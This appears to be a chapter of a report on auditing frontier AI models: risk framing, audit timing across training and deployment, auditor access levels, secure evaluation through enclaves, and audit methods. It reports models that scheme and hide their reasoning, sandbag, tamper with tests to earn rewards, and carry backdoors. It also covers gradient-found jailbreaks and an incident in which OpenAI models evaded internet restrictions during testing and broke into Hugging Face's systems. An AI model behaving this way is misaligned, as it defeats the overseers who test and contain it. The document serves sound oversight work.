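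Users can also add affordances after an audit. Sharkey and colleagues expected them to supply new scaffolding, and in 2023 people were already using programs such as AutoGPT to turn language models into autonomous agents. If the developer publishes the weights, it has little control over what people connect them to. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks developers to test models with tools and scaffolding that match the expected use, including known uses of similar models. This covers foreseeable additions but not tools that don't exist yet. Auditors can allow for some of the remaining uncertainty by testing with more tools than the product offers and stating which additions would invalidate their conclusion.

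Finally, the chain does not quantify risk. Sharkey and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether a highly capable model without tools needs a deeper audit than a mediocre one with a bank login. Multiplying scores for capabilities and affordances would be misleading, because the two can rise together. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a highly capable model is a more attractive target for thieves and may be better at escaping or at persuading people to give it access.

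Other methods do not readily produce a numerical risk estimate either, at least for loss of control. To estimate a risk, analysts usually divide a scenario into steps, assign a probability to each and combine the probabilities. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that this is possible for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. Loss of control has no agreed list of steps, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no propensity test mature enough to provide reliable inputs. Dividing a loss-of-control scenario into steps is more useful for identifying what to investigate than for ranking systems by risk.

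### Risk in society and in the company

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most questions about AI safety make no sense without a specified setting. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, they discuss phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They therefore place the main defences outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

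The chain in the Apollo framework leaves out the victim's defences, even though the same chatbot can help a criminal do more damage to a company that has no email scanner. The EU code does cover defences, since its sources of risk include the balance between attack and defence and the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. This position is more useful for auditors. The phishing argument is also weaker for agents, because an agent that builds the fake page, sends the email and collects the passwords has plenty of evidence about what it is doing, while a chatbot that drafts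 the email may have no information about the link.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues more broadly that harm can emerge from the interaction of technology, people and the institutions around them. Testing a model's capabilities can help predict such harm but does not measure it directly. For example, a companion chatbot may have no dangerous skills and no tools, yet some of its users may become dependent on it. An auditor using the Apollo framework would record how many users the chatbot has, but would have to study those users to discover the dependence.

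Carlucci and colleagues look for risk inside the company by studying a coding agent at an imaginary AI developer. They use methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even though no single part has failed. For example, a reviewer might approve a hundred small code changes, each reasonable, that together give the agent far more freedom than anyone intended. A monitor that takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm may also work as designed and still be too slow for an agent that makes changes in seconds.

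Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the developer's controls from published safety policies, laws and research. In these sources, they found nobody responsible for maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the AI, or reporting incidents. They found someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could shrink it. They stress that real companies may have people in these roles without saying so, and that other analysts might draw the controls differently. An auditor with access to the company could find out who, if anyone, does each job.

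The Apollo chain includes governance, but it runs in one direction, from decisions to effects. An AI agent used inside a developer can create a loop if it writes code for the software that monitors it or helps train the next model, because its behaviour then helps cause later behaviour.

### Permissions and the 2026 threat map

The *Playbook* separates permissions from affordances. An affordance gives a system access to something, while a permission authorises it to use its capabilities through that access. A system might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts. The manufacturer could let its agent keep the bank login but authorise it only to draft payments, so that an employee would again check them.

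*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests a way to decide which permissions to remove. In its invented example, an intelligence agency's AI assistant must summarise notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst who is cleared only for secret material. Some lines have no classification marking. The assistant might wrongly mark them all as top secret, mark them all as unclassified, or include them in the summary unmarked.

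Pistillo and colleagues list the four affordances and ten permissions that these mistakes would require. They then withdraw the permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. This blocks all three mistakes without removing any affordance, and the assistant can still propose markings for a person to confirm. The method can prevent only the mistakes that a test reveals, and it assumes that the agency can enforce the restrictions.

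Restrictions may also weaken over time. The *Playbook* warns that companies and governments will have strong reasons to give capable systems more access. It describes a future "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough capability, access and permission for a single malfunction to cause loss of control. It speculates that most paths from that state eventually end in loss of control.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026) applies these ideas to AI systems that help build other AI systems. It traces ways such a system could pass its own misaligned goals to its successors. The map assumes that a developer uses the system for AI research and that the system is highly capable, misaligned and prone to scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developer does not share. These conditions correspond closely to deployment context,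 capability and propensity. The map covers only paths in which the AI carries out the steps without human involvement, and it does not assume that the AI performs every step perfectly or avoids detection.

Apollo Research planned further work on the map's mechanisms, outcomes and countermeasures. For now, the map describes what could happen if all the conditions held, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. An auditor can learn from company records whether a model does AI research, and can test how capable it is. The propensity to scheme is much harder to check, because a scheming model tries to hide its intentions, and a developer could use such a model without knowing that it schemes.

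## What do auditors check at each stage of development and deployment?

Before training starts, an auditor can still persuade a developer not to build a model, but has nothing to test. Auditors can test the model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has paid for the training, and its own staff may have used the model for months. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) therefore recommends that outsiders examine a model during development, just before deployment and afterwards.

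Sharkey and colleagues tie their five kinds of audit to the causes of risk rather than to dates. They also propose that developers get an audit before giving a system new affordances. This would apply to product launches, but also to giving a model to the company's own engineers or adding web search to a chatbot already on sale. The audits fall roughly in the following order, with governance audits relevant throughout.

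| Stage | Main audits | Decisions that a finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for training | Training design | Whether to train, on what data and at what scale |
| Training run | System evaluations, security | Whether to continue, adjust or pause |
| First internal use | Deployment, security, system evaluations | Which staff get the model, and with what access |
| Release | Deployment, system evaluations | Whether to release, to whom and with which safeguards |
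| Public operation | System evaluations, security | Whether to add safeguards or restrict access |
| Later updates | System evaluations, plus deployment or training design depending on the change | Whether the update goes ahead |
| Withdrawal | Security | How to cut off access, and what to do with remaining copies |

### Planning and training

Suppose a developer plans a model that will use ten times as much computing power as its last one. Training will start in January. The company's engineers will begin using an unfinished version as a coding agent in mid-April, and the developer wants to release the finished model on 30 June.

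In December, auditors can read the training plan, which should cover the data, the amount of computation, the training methods, any tools the model will have during training, and the tests the developer intends to run along the way. Auditors can also test the developer's smaller models and extrapolate to the larger one. Anderljung and colleagues want these findings to inform whether the developer trains the model and how tightly it secures it, since someone could steal a dangerous model before its release. Sharkey and colleagues go further, proposing that developers register the riskiest training runs in advance and that a publicly accountable institution decide whether they go ahead.

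Training with more computation generally produces a more capable model, but Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could accurately predict from the amount of computation when a particular skill would appear. They therefore recommend that developers scale up gradually and have each model audited before training a slightly larger one. They give a thousandfold jump as an example of what to avoid, but do not say whether a tenfold jump is acceptable.

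Once training is under way, auditors can test checkpoints. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why tests of the finished model are a poor substitute. A model's tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to word it innocently. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can also change during training. When OpenAI trained its o3 model to improve its capabilities, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor who tested only the final version could measure the higher rate but would not know that this training had raised it. With the checkpoints, an auditor can see when the rate rose and check what the developer was training the model on at the time.

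Training tasks are also worth checking. If a coding task rewards a model for passing a test, and the model can pass by tampering with the test, the model may learn to cheat. Auditors can sample tasks at random and check whether a model can earn the reward without doing the work. Anthropic reviews its own training tasks for bad incentives, but has acknowledged that it missed some problems before training.

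A bad test result during training can lead the developer to pause the run, change the data or tighten security. It doesn't settle whether the finished product will be safe, because the developer may not yet have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or built its filters. Sharkey and colleagues see little purpose in these tests unless the developer has committed in advance to act on the results. The developer could write some of these commitments into the training code, so that a worrying score stops the run automatically.

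Testing during training need not delay a release, since outsiders can test a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, while training continues. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with pilots in which the developer runs the outsiders' tests on its own checkpoints. These pilots are easy to arrange, but the outsiders would have to trust the developer to report the results honestly.

Company policies can be vague about when to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy 0% for evaluation frequency because the policy sets neither a time interval nor an amount of added computation after which the developer must test again. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms at that point (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its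 models during training*).

### The first day inside the company

In mid-April the model still has no customers, but its affordances increase sharply when the engineers give it access to the company's code, some login credentials and a share of the company's computers. Sharkey and colleagues would count this as a deployment, because their deployment audits cover access by a developer's own researchers.

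At this stage, auditors can check which staff can use the model and what it can access. They can also try to break out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and see whether anyone notices. They cannot yet know how the model behaves over months of real work, because there are no logs of it. Their findings could lead the developer to remove some permissions, limit the model to a small team or delay its use.

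A review just before release comes too late for any of this. If outside testers get the model four weeks before the launch on 30 June, the engineers will already have used it for about seven weeks. The testers could not prevent anything that went wrong in April, and without access to the developer's internal systems they would probably not discover it either. A model that the company uses only internally might never get a pre-release review.

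In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed one possible remedy, a compulsory wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code that identifies its exact weights without revealing them. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. If the developer filed the hash on 15 April, a 10-day wait would delay the engineers until 25 April, and a 90-day wait would delay them until 14 July, two weeks after the planned release.

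The developer could keep training the next checkpoint during the wait. annawang rejected a stricter rule that would pause training, partly because it would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. Engineers could always use an older version of the model.

The proposal would give testers time before a model enters daily use. But it exempts safety testing, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Auditors would therefore need to check the test environment before anyone runs a dangerous test in it. Sharkey and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators of highly capable models assess the risk of some experiments in advance, because an experiment designed to bring out dangerous behaviour can itself be dangerous.

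### The weeks before release

Once a model has its filters and refusal training, auditors can test something close to the product. They can try to misuse it as criminals might, attack its safeguards, and work out what the developer should tell firms that build on it. They cannot yet know what millions of users will find, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend releasing the model in stages, perhaps to trusted researchers first and the public last, with an audit before each stage. They are stricter about publishing the weights. Because a developer cannot take the weights back, they say it should publish them only after showing that the risks are small.

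Anderljung and colleagues recommended that the frontier models of 2023 undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny before deployment. OpenAI had spent six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, though outsiders may not have been involved for all of that time. By comparison, new medicines and aircraft designs can go through several years of testing.

Outside evaluators usually get much less time. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that assessment windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and that developers often cut them to days. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses and bring out some capabilities, but they usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom scaffolding or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

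The EU's code of practice asks developers to allow at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most evaluations. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The two periods are similar in length, but the EU's is a minimum while the US's is a maximum. The US period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

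In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed the resulting voluntary framework, which concerns models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government had not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered.

Auditors need time to test the model, and the developer needs time to act on what they find. Suppose the auditors discover on 22 June that the model will help plan a cyberattack if the user splits the request into ten steps. The developer could probably adjust a filter before the 30 June launch, but retraining the model and testing it again would delay the launch, which customers and investors may already be expecting. Developers are therefore more likely to respond to late findings by changing the filter than by retraining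 the model. Anderljung and colleagues blame the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX partly on a certification process that was rushed to meet the company's delivery schedule.

A longer window, though, takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during the audit, so the auditors could spend four weeks on a version that differs substantially from the one released. Testing checkpoints from January onward would help, because the auditors could prepare their tools early and use the final weeks to look for changes.

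### After release

After a model is released to the public, auditors can study how it behaves in real conversations and review complaints and incident reports. Users have often discovered capabilities that testers missed, for example by finding better prompts. There are too many conversations for people to read them all, but auditors can have another model score a large number of them and then check a small sample by hand.

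Some harms will still be invisible to auditors, such as those that take years to develop or those that users cause with private copies of published weights. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can respond to a finding by improving safeguards, restricting access or recalling the model.

Updates raise the earlier questions again. Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit when a developer changes a system's prompt, reference database or tools. Under their proposal, the amount of auditing for further training would again depend on how much capability the training may add. Aviation regulators likewise examine an alteration to an existing aircraft less closely than a new design. But outsiders can't audit an update until they know about it, and Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers often change their systems before giving outsiders access.

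Withdrawing a model is simple only when the developer holds every copy. In that case, auditors can check that customers and staff have lost access, that agents running on the model have stopped, and that the developer has secured or deleted the weights. Sharkey and colleagues propose tracking all copies of the most capable models from the start, which would make this check much easier, though auditors still could not rule out a stolen copy. Products built on the old model, such as the hospital's chatbot, would also need retesting on the replacement model.

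### How often auditors should return

Brundage and colleagues propose timing reviews according to how fast things change. Governance, safety culture, security and incident-handling procedures change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger a review of whether the company's controls worked and whether it made a sensible decision. The product's settings and behaviour, and the way people use it, can change from one day to the next, so software would monitor them continuously and raise an alert when the system moved outside the limits that the auditors had approved.

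For the example model, auditors might study the developer's release procedures every January, review the decisions to start internal use in April and to launch in June, and run the same automated tests on the public product every night. A scheduled visit gives the company time to prepare, so Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced spot checks, which inspectors already use in food safety and nuclear safeguards. They are wary of letting the developer choose when reviews happen, because the developer may invite auditors when it expects a good result.

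Reviews triggered by events have a different weakness: auditors depend on the developer to tell them about many of the events, such as a new permission for an internal agent, because only the developer can see them. Charnock and colleagues prefer to keep outside evaluators in the company continuously, much as the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. Their proposal is compatible with annual reviews because it mainly concerns agents' permissions, monitoring and alignment, which change much faster than a board's procedures.

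### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to list the conditions it depends on. In one version, which they call live certification, a certificate might cover one version of the model with a particular filter and no internet access. If the developer then adds web search, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until auditors have reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is an expiry date. Either would help with configuration drift, because customers could see that a conclusion no longer described the product. Similarly, an aviation organisation has to apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

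Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to count as material, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on an equivalent for AI, such as how much more capable a model must become before it needs a new certificate. AI developers also change their products far more often than aircraft makers do, and the effects of those changes may be subtle.

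Even an agreed threshold for review could fail if auditors compared the wrong versions. Suppose a developer adjusts its filter every week, each version lets through 1% more harmful requests than the last, and a 5% increase triggers a review. If auditors compare each version with the previous one, they will never hold a review, even though the filter will let through about 68% more harmful requests after a year (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68). The fifth adjustment will trigger a review if they instead compare each version with the one they originally certified.

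A low threshold also has drawbacks, because a full audit after every adjustment would exhaust both the auditors and the developer. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing. The break-in was a serious incident, and few updates would justify that much effort. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors not to overreact to changes and suggest more automated checks, which could show when a change is large enough for people to investigate. One early tool, stampr-AI, checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the same connection that customers use.

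The trigger that Sharkey and colleagues propose avoids part of this problem, because a developer knows when it has given a system a new tool or login, whereas a gain in capability is hard to measure. But their list of affordances includes the number of people a system reaches, so a literal reading would require an audit for every new customer. A workable rule would need to list the changes that always require an audit, such as new weights, internet access or permission to spend money, and set a number of users above which growth also requires one.

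## What access do auditors need, and how is it kept secure?

Frequent audits achieve little if auditors have only the access a customer has. If a public chatbot never writes working malware, for example, an auditor with an ordinary account cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. To find out, the auditor needs access that only the developer can provide, such as access to a copy of the model without those safeguards.

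### What each kind of access allows

With black-box access, auditors send inputs to a system and study the outputs. They can run benchmarks and search for jailbreaks, by hand or with software. The developer can give them more access than the public has by turning off filters or providing a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Auditors can use this to check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), though a model that has learned to make its written reasoning look innocent could still mislead them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 and, in some cases, versions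 with fewer safeguards or direct access to the chain of thought.

Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. A black-box auditor who asks it 100 times will typically estimate that figure to within about nine percentage points, while a gray-box auditor can read the probability directly.

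With white-box access, auditors can examine and change everything in the model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output.

Researchers disagree about how to classify fine-tuning access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as gray-box, and reserves white-box for access that also lets auditors change what the training rewards. An audit report should list what the auditors could do, because the term "gray-box access" is ambiguous.

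Much of the evidence auditors need is outside the model, and Casper and colleagues call access to it "outside-the-box". Training data can show whether a model worked out an answer or had already seen it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the model saw similar drawings in training, and people have posted many TikZ animals online. Logs show what staff and agents did with a model. Incident reports, meeting notes and decision records can show whether managers acted on a warning. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff about matters that nobody wrote down.

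### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access and a little documentation, which was all that outside auditors of the leading models were then publicly known to have had. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, and their choice affects what they find. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

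Auditors can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model's refusal, which is much more efficient than guessing. Some of the resulting prompts look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Attackers have found prompts this way on openly available models and then used them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors with only black-box access can do the same, so access to the audited model's gradients is less of an advantage than it first appears.

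White-box access may also help auditors show that a problem is absent. Suppose they worry that a model tailors its answers to match users' politics. With black-box access, they can only compare the answers it gives to users who call themselves liberal or conservative. White-box access also lets them train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model may not represent the user's politics at all, in which case it cannot tailor its answers to them. This is better evidence than unbiased answers, but it isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed.

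Fine-tuning can reveal capabilities that a model has learned not to display. Researchers have also almost entirely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot fine-tune the model to test for either problem.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose their access and methods, and should have deeper access when closer scrutiny is needed. They warn that a weak audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system that doesn't deserve their trust.

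*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing is easy to repeat, exposes fewer secrets and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible. Auditors who make a model misbehave by altering its activations have found a danger that matters if someone steals or publishes the weights, but they should not report it as a flaw that a customer could trigger.

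Anthropic later tested the value of deeper access by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking teams with different access to find it. But as of January 2026, *Expanding External Access* found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so most of the evidence for these methods comes from models with public weights. Casper also co-wrote that paper and the one by Brundage and colleagues, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker support than it seems.

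### Three access levels and the EU's "appropriate"

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that includes. *Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access to make the term more concrete. These levels describe what auditors receive, whereas AI Assurance Levels grade confidence in an audit's conclusion.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
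|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and removable filters | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, safeguards, outline of training data, brief statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and staff access rules |
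| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A larger jump, when the release depends on the results |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

On this reading, AL1 is the least a developer can offer under the code. Part of the argument is inferred from the code's rules on monitoring after release, which require developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. The inference is that sharing the same things before release would probably carry similar costs and security risks, so developers should do that too. This is sensible, but a regulator might not agree that the code requires it. *Expanding External Access* acknowledges that the code is open to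 interpretation and that best practice may not be enough to comply.

AL1 is also more demanding than one would expect from the phrase "best practice". Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, rather than the 20 business days AL1 specifies. AL1 also includes access to the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which an attacker would value, even though the paper summarises it as black-box access with "minimal information".

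Some access has improved since. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that by September, frontier companies had committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. That should help auditors get logs and interviews, but it may not include the weights, since a company can keep those from most of its employees.

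### Matching the access to the claim

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. Even full access to a model's weights would not show whether the board read a safety report. The table lists some claims a developer might make and the least access that could support each one.

| Claim | Least access needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Our chatbot refuses nearly all plain requests for malware" | An ordinary account | Anyone can test this by asking |
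| "Our model lacks the skill to write malware" | A helpful-only version without filters, preferably with fine-tuning | Refusals can hide the skill |
| "Customers cannot fine-tune away the refusals" | Fine-tuning | Prompts leave the weights unchanged |
| "We removed virology papers from the training data" | Searches of the data and records of the filtering | A model may know virology from other sources |
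| "We sell the version you tested" | A reliable identifier for each version | Different versions can give the same answers in a short test |
| "We monitor every agent our staff use" | Logs, lists of permissions and interviews | Tests of the model do not show where staff run it |
| "Our board saw the test results before release" | Dated decision records and interviews | The public announcement may leave this out |

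Even this access may not settle the question, because logs can be incomplete and staff can misremember. An auditor who gets less access should draw a narrower conclusion. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. They also want disputes to go to a fair arbitration process.

### Why developers limit access

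Developers' main fear is theft of the weights, which are expensive to produce. Access that doesn't include the weights can also expose trade secrets. Researchers have used the word probabilities a model returns to work out details of its internal structure, and a competitor could copy these details or the developer's training methods. An auditor who works for several companies might unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

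Privacy is another obstacle. Training data may contain personal information, and data protection law may restrict whom a developer can share it with. Some material is also hazardous. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked transcript of a biology test might help someone make a weapon.

Companies also have reasons to limit access that serve their own interests more than the public's. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims. Casper and colleagues add that an audit might expose poor risk management and lead to legal liability. They also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a good argument about trade secrets but a weaker one about model weights, because few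 employees need to copy them.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions confidential. If the questions get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Developers can also tailor a product to a test they know in detail, as Volkswagen did with software that detected an official emissions test.

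Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict formally. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_D the information it requires from the auditor, and let P_A and R_A be the same for the auditor. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P_D ∩ R_A ≠ ∅ and P_A ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

Auditors and developers each need information that the other wants to hide. For example, an auditor may need to study activations that the developer considers secret, while the developer wants to monitor the auditor's prompts to check for misuse of the model.

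Outsiders usually test a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the developer's servers, so the developer can read every question. It may promise not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept another set fully private.

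Auditors can also find less when they keep their methods secret from the developer. After an outside group audited one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving auditors more access and information.

### Bringing the auditors to the model

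Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let auditors run white-box tests remotely. Auditors write a test using a mock version of the model, then the developer runs it on the real one and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if auditors can run any test they like. Someone still has to vet the requests, because certain results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Developers have tried limited versions, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, but the developer can usually see the test.

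For an on-site review, auditors work at the company on monitored computers. The company gives them temporary accounts, limits each person to the files they need and records what they open. AI companies have begun to allow such visits. *Landmark new METR report* (80,000 Hours, 2026) describes how METR placed a tester, David Rein, inside Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI. These visits work well for checking logs, permissions and monitoring, but they do little to hide the auditors' questions from the company, because it owns the computers.

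A clean team is a small group with sole access to sensitive material. Companies negotiating a merger use clean teams to compare confidential information without giving it to staff who could exploit it. In an AI audit, two specialists might read the full biology transcripts under a strict nondisclosure agreement and tell the lead auditor only whether the transcripts support the developer's claim. Other specialists might examine security, so that no one person learns everything. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from mergers rather than from any AI audit. One drawback is that the lead auditor has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it.

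### Hiding the questions and the weights

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator should be unable to look inside. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) use one to hide an auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor.

1. The developer or the auditor starts an enclave on a cloud computer. Its chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that the cloud company cannot read.
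2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Each side compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects and stops if they differ.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. If part of the code is secret, a tool checks that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
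5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had much to protect. In 2026, Google used the method with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested Gemini on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own private questions. Trask and colleagues describe how the method worked but do not report how safely Gemini answered.

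The pilot gave a weaker guarantee than the design is meant to provide. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the service that signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI also had to accept some proprietary Google code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. The pilot therefore protects the questions well against accidental leaks, but less well against a developer determined to obtain them.

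It is also unclear how well the method will scale, because the pilot used a small model on a single chip and the largest models need many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that nobody knows how well existing enclaves would withstand a determined attack. The method adds less than 5% to the computing needed, and Trask and colleagues found legal agreements and code review to be the bigger burden. An enclave also cannot replace an interview or reveal an incident that the company never recorded.

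Bucknall and colleagues suggest a less technical alternative in which a neutral intermediary sees both the model and the test and confirms to each side what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer. They test public products from ordinary accounts, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. For example, a researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to test whether it helps with cyberattacks may lose the account or face legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave such researchers comprehensive protection. More than a year earlier, many AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders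 to find and report flaws.

Stanford HAI proposes a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one in March 2024. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection through company policies, accepted ways of reporting flaws and guidance from the US Department of Justice.

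A safe harbor would protect a researcher's account, but it would not provide access to weights, logs or a helpful-only model. Its main benefit is that many more people could look for failures, including specialists whom no developer would think to hire. But it would be hard to administer, because a researcher's jailbreak can look just like a criminal's. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, and would still hold them responsible for harm. A developer that decides for itself who counts as a good-faith researcher could exclude its critics.

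## Which methods do auditors use, and what can the results show?

An auditor with good access still has to pick a method that suits the claim being audited. Most outside work on language models consists of tests, but auditors can also attack a product's safeguards, look inside the model, repeat the developer's own tests, read its records and question its staff.

| Method | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
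|---|---|---|
| Private capability tests | The model can do a task, or failed at it with a stated amount of help | Whether more help would have changed the result |
| Red-teaming | The system can fail in a particular way | How often it fails in ordinary use |
| Safeguard tests | The safeguards held against attackers with certain skills, tools and time | Whether better attackers would get through |
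| Propensity tests | The model tends to behave a certain way in the situations tested | Its behaviour elsewhere, or when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Inspection of internals | The model's activations contain signs of certain knowledge or aims | Whether those signs explain its behaviour |
| Repeating the company's tests | The company reported its results correctly | Whether it chose the right tests |
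| Log and document review | What staff and agents did, and when | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Interviews | Why people made a decision, and what doubts they had | Whether they remember correctly and speak frankly |

### Testing what a model can do

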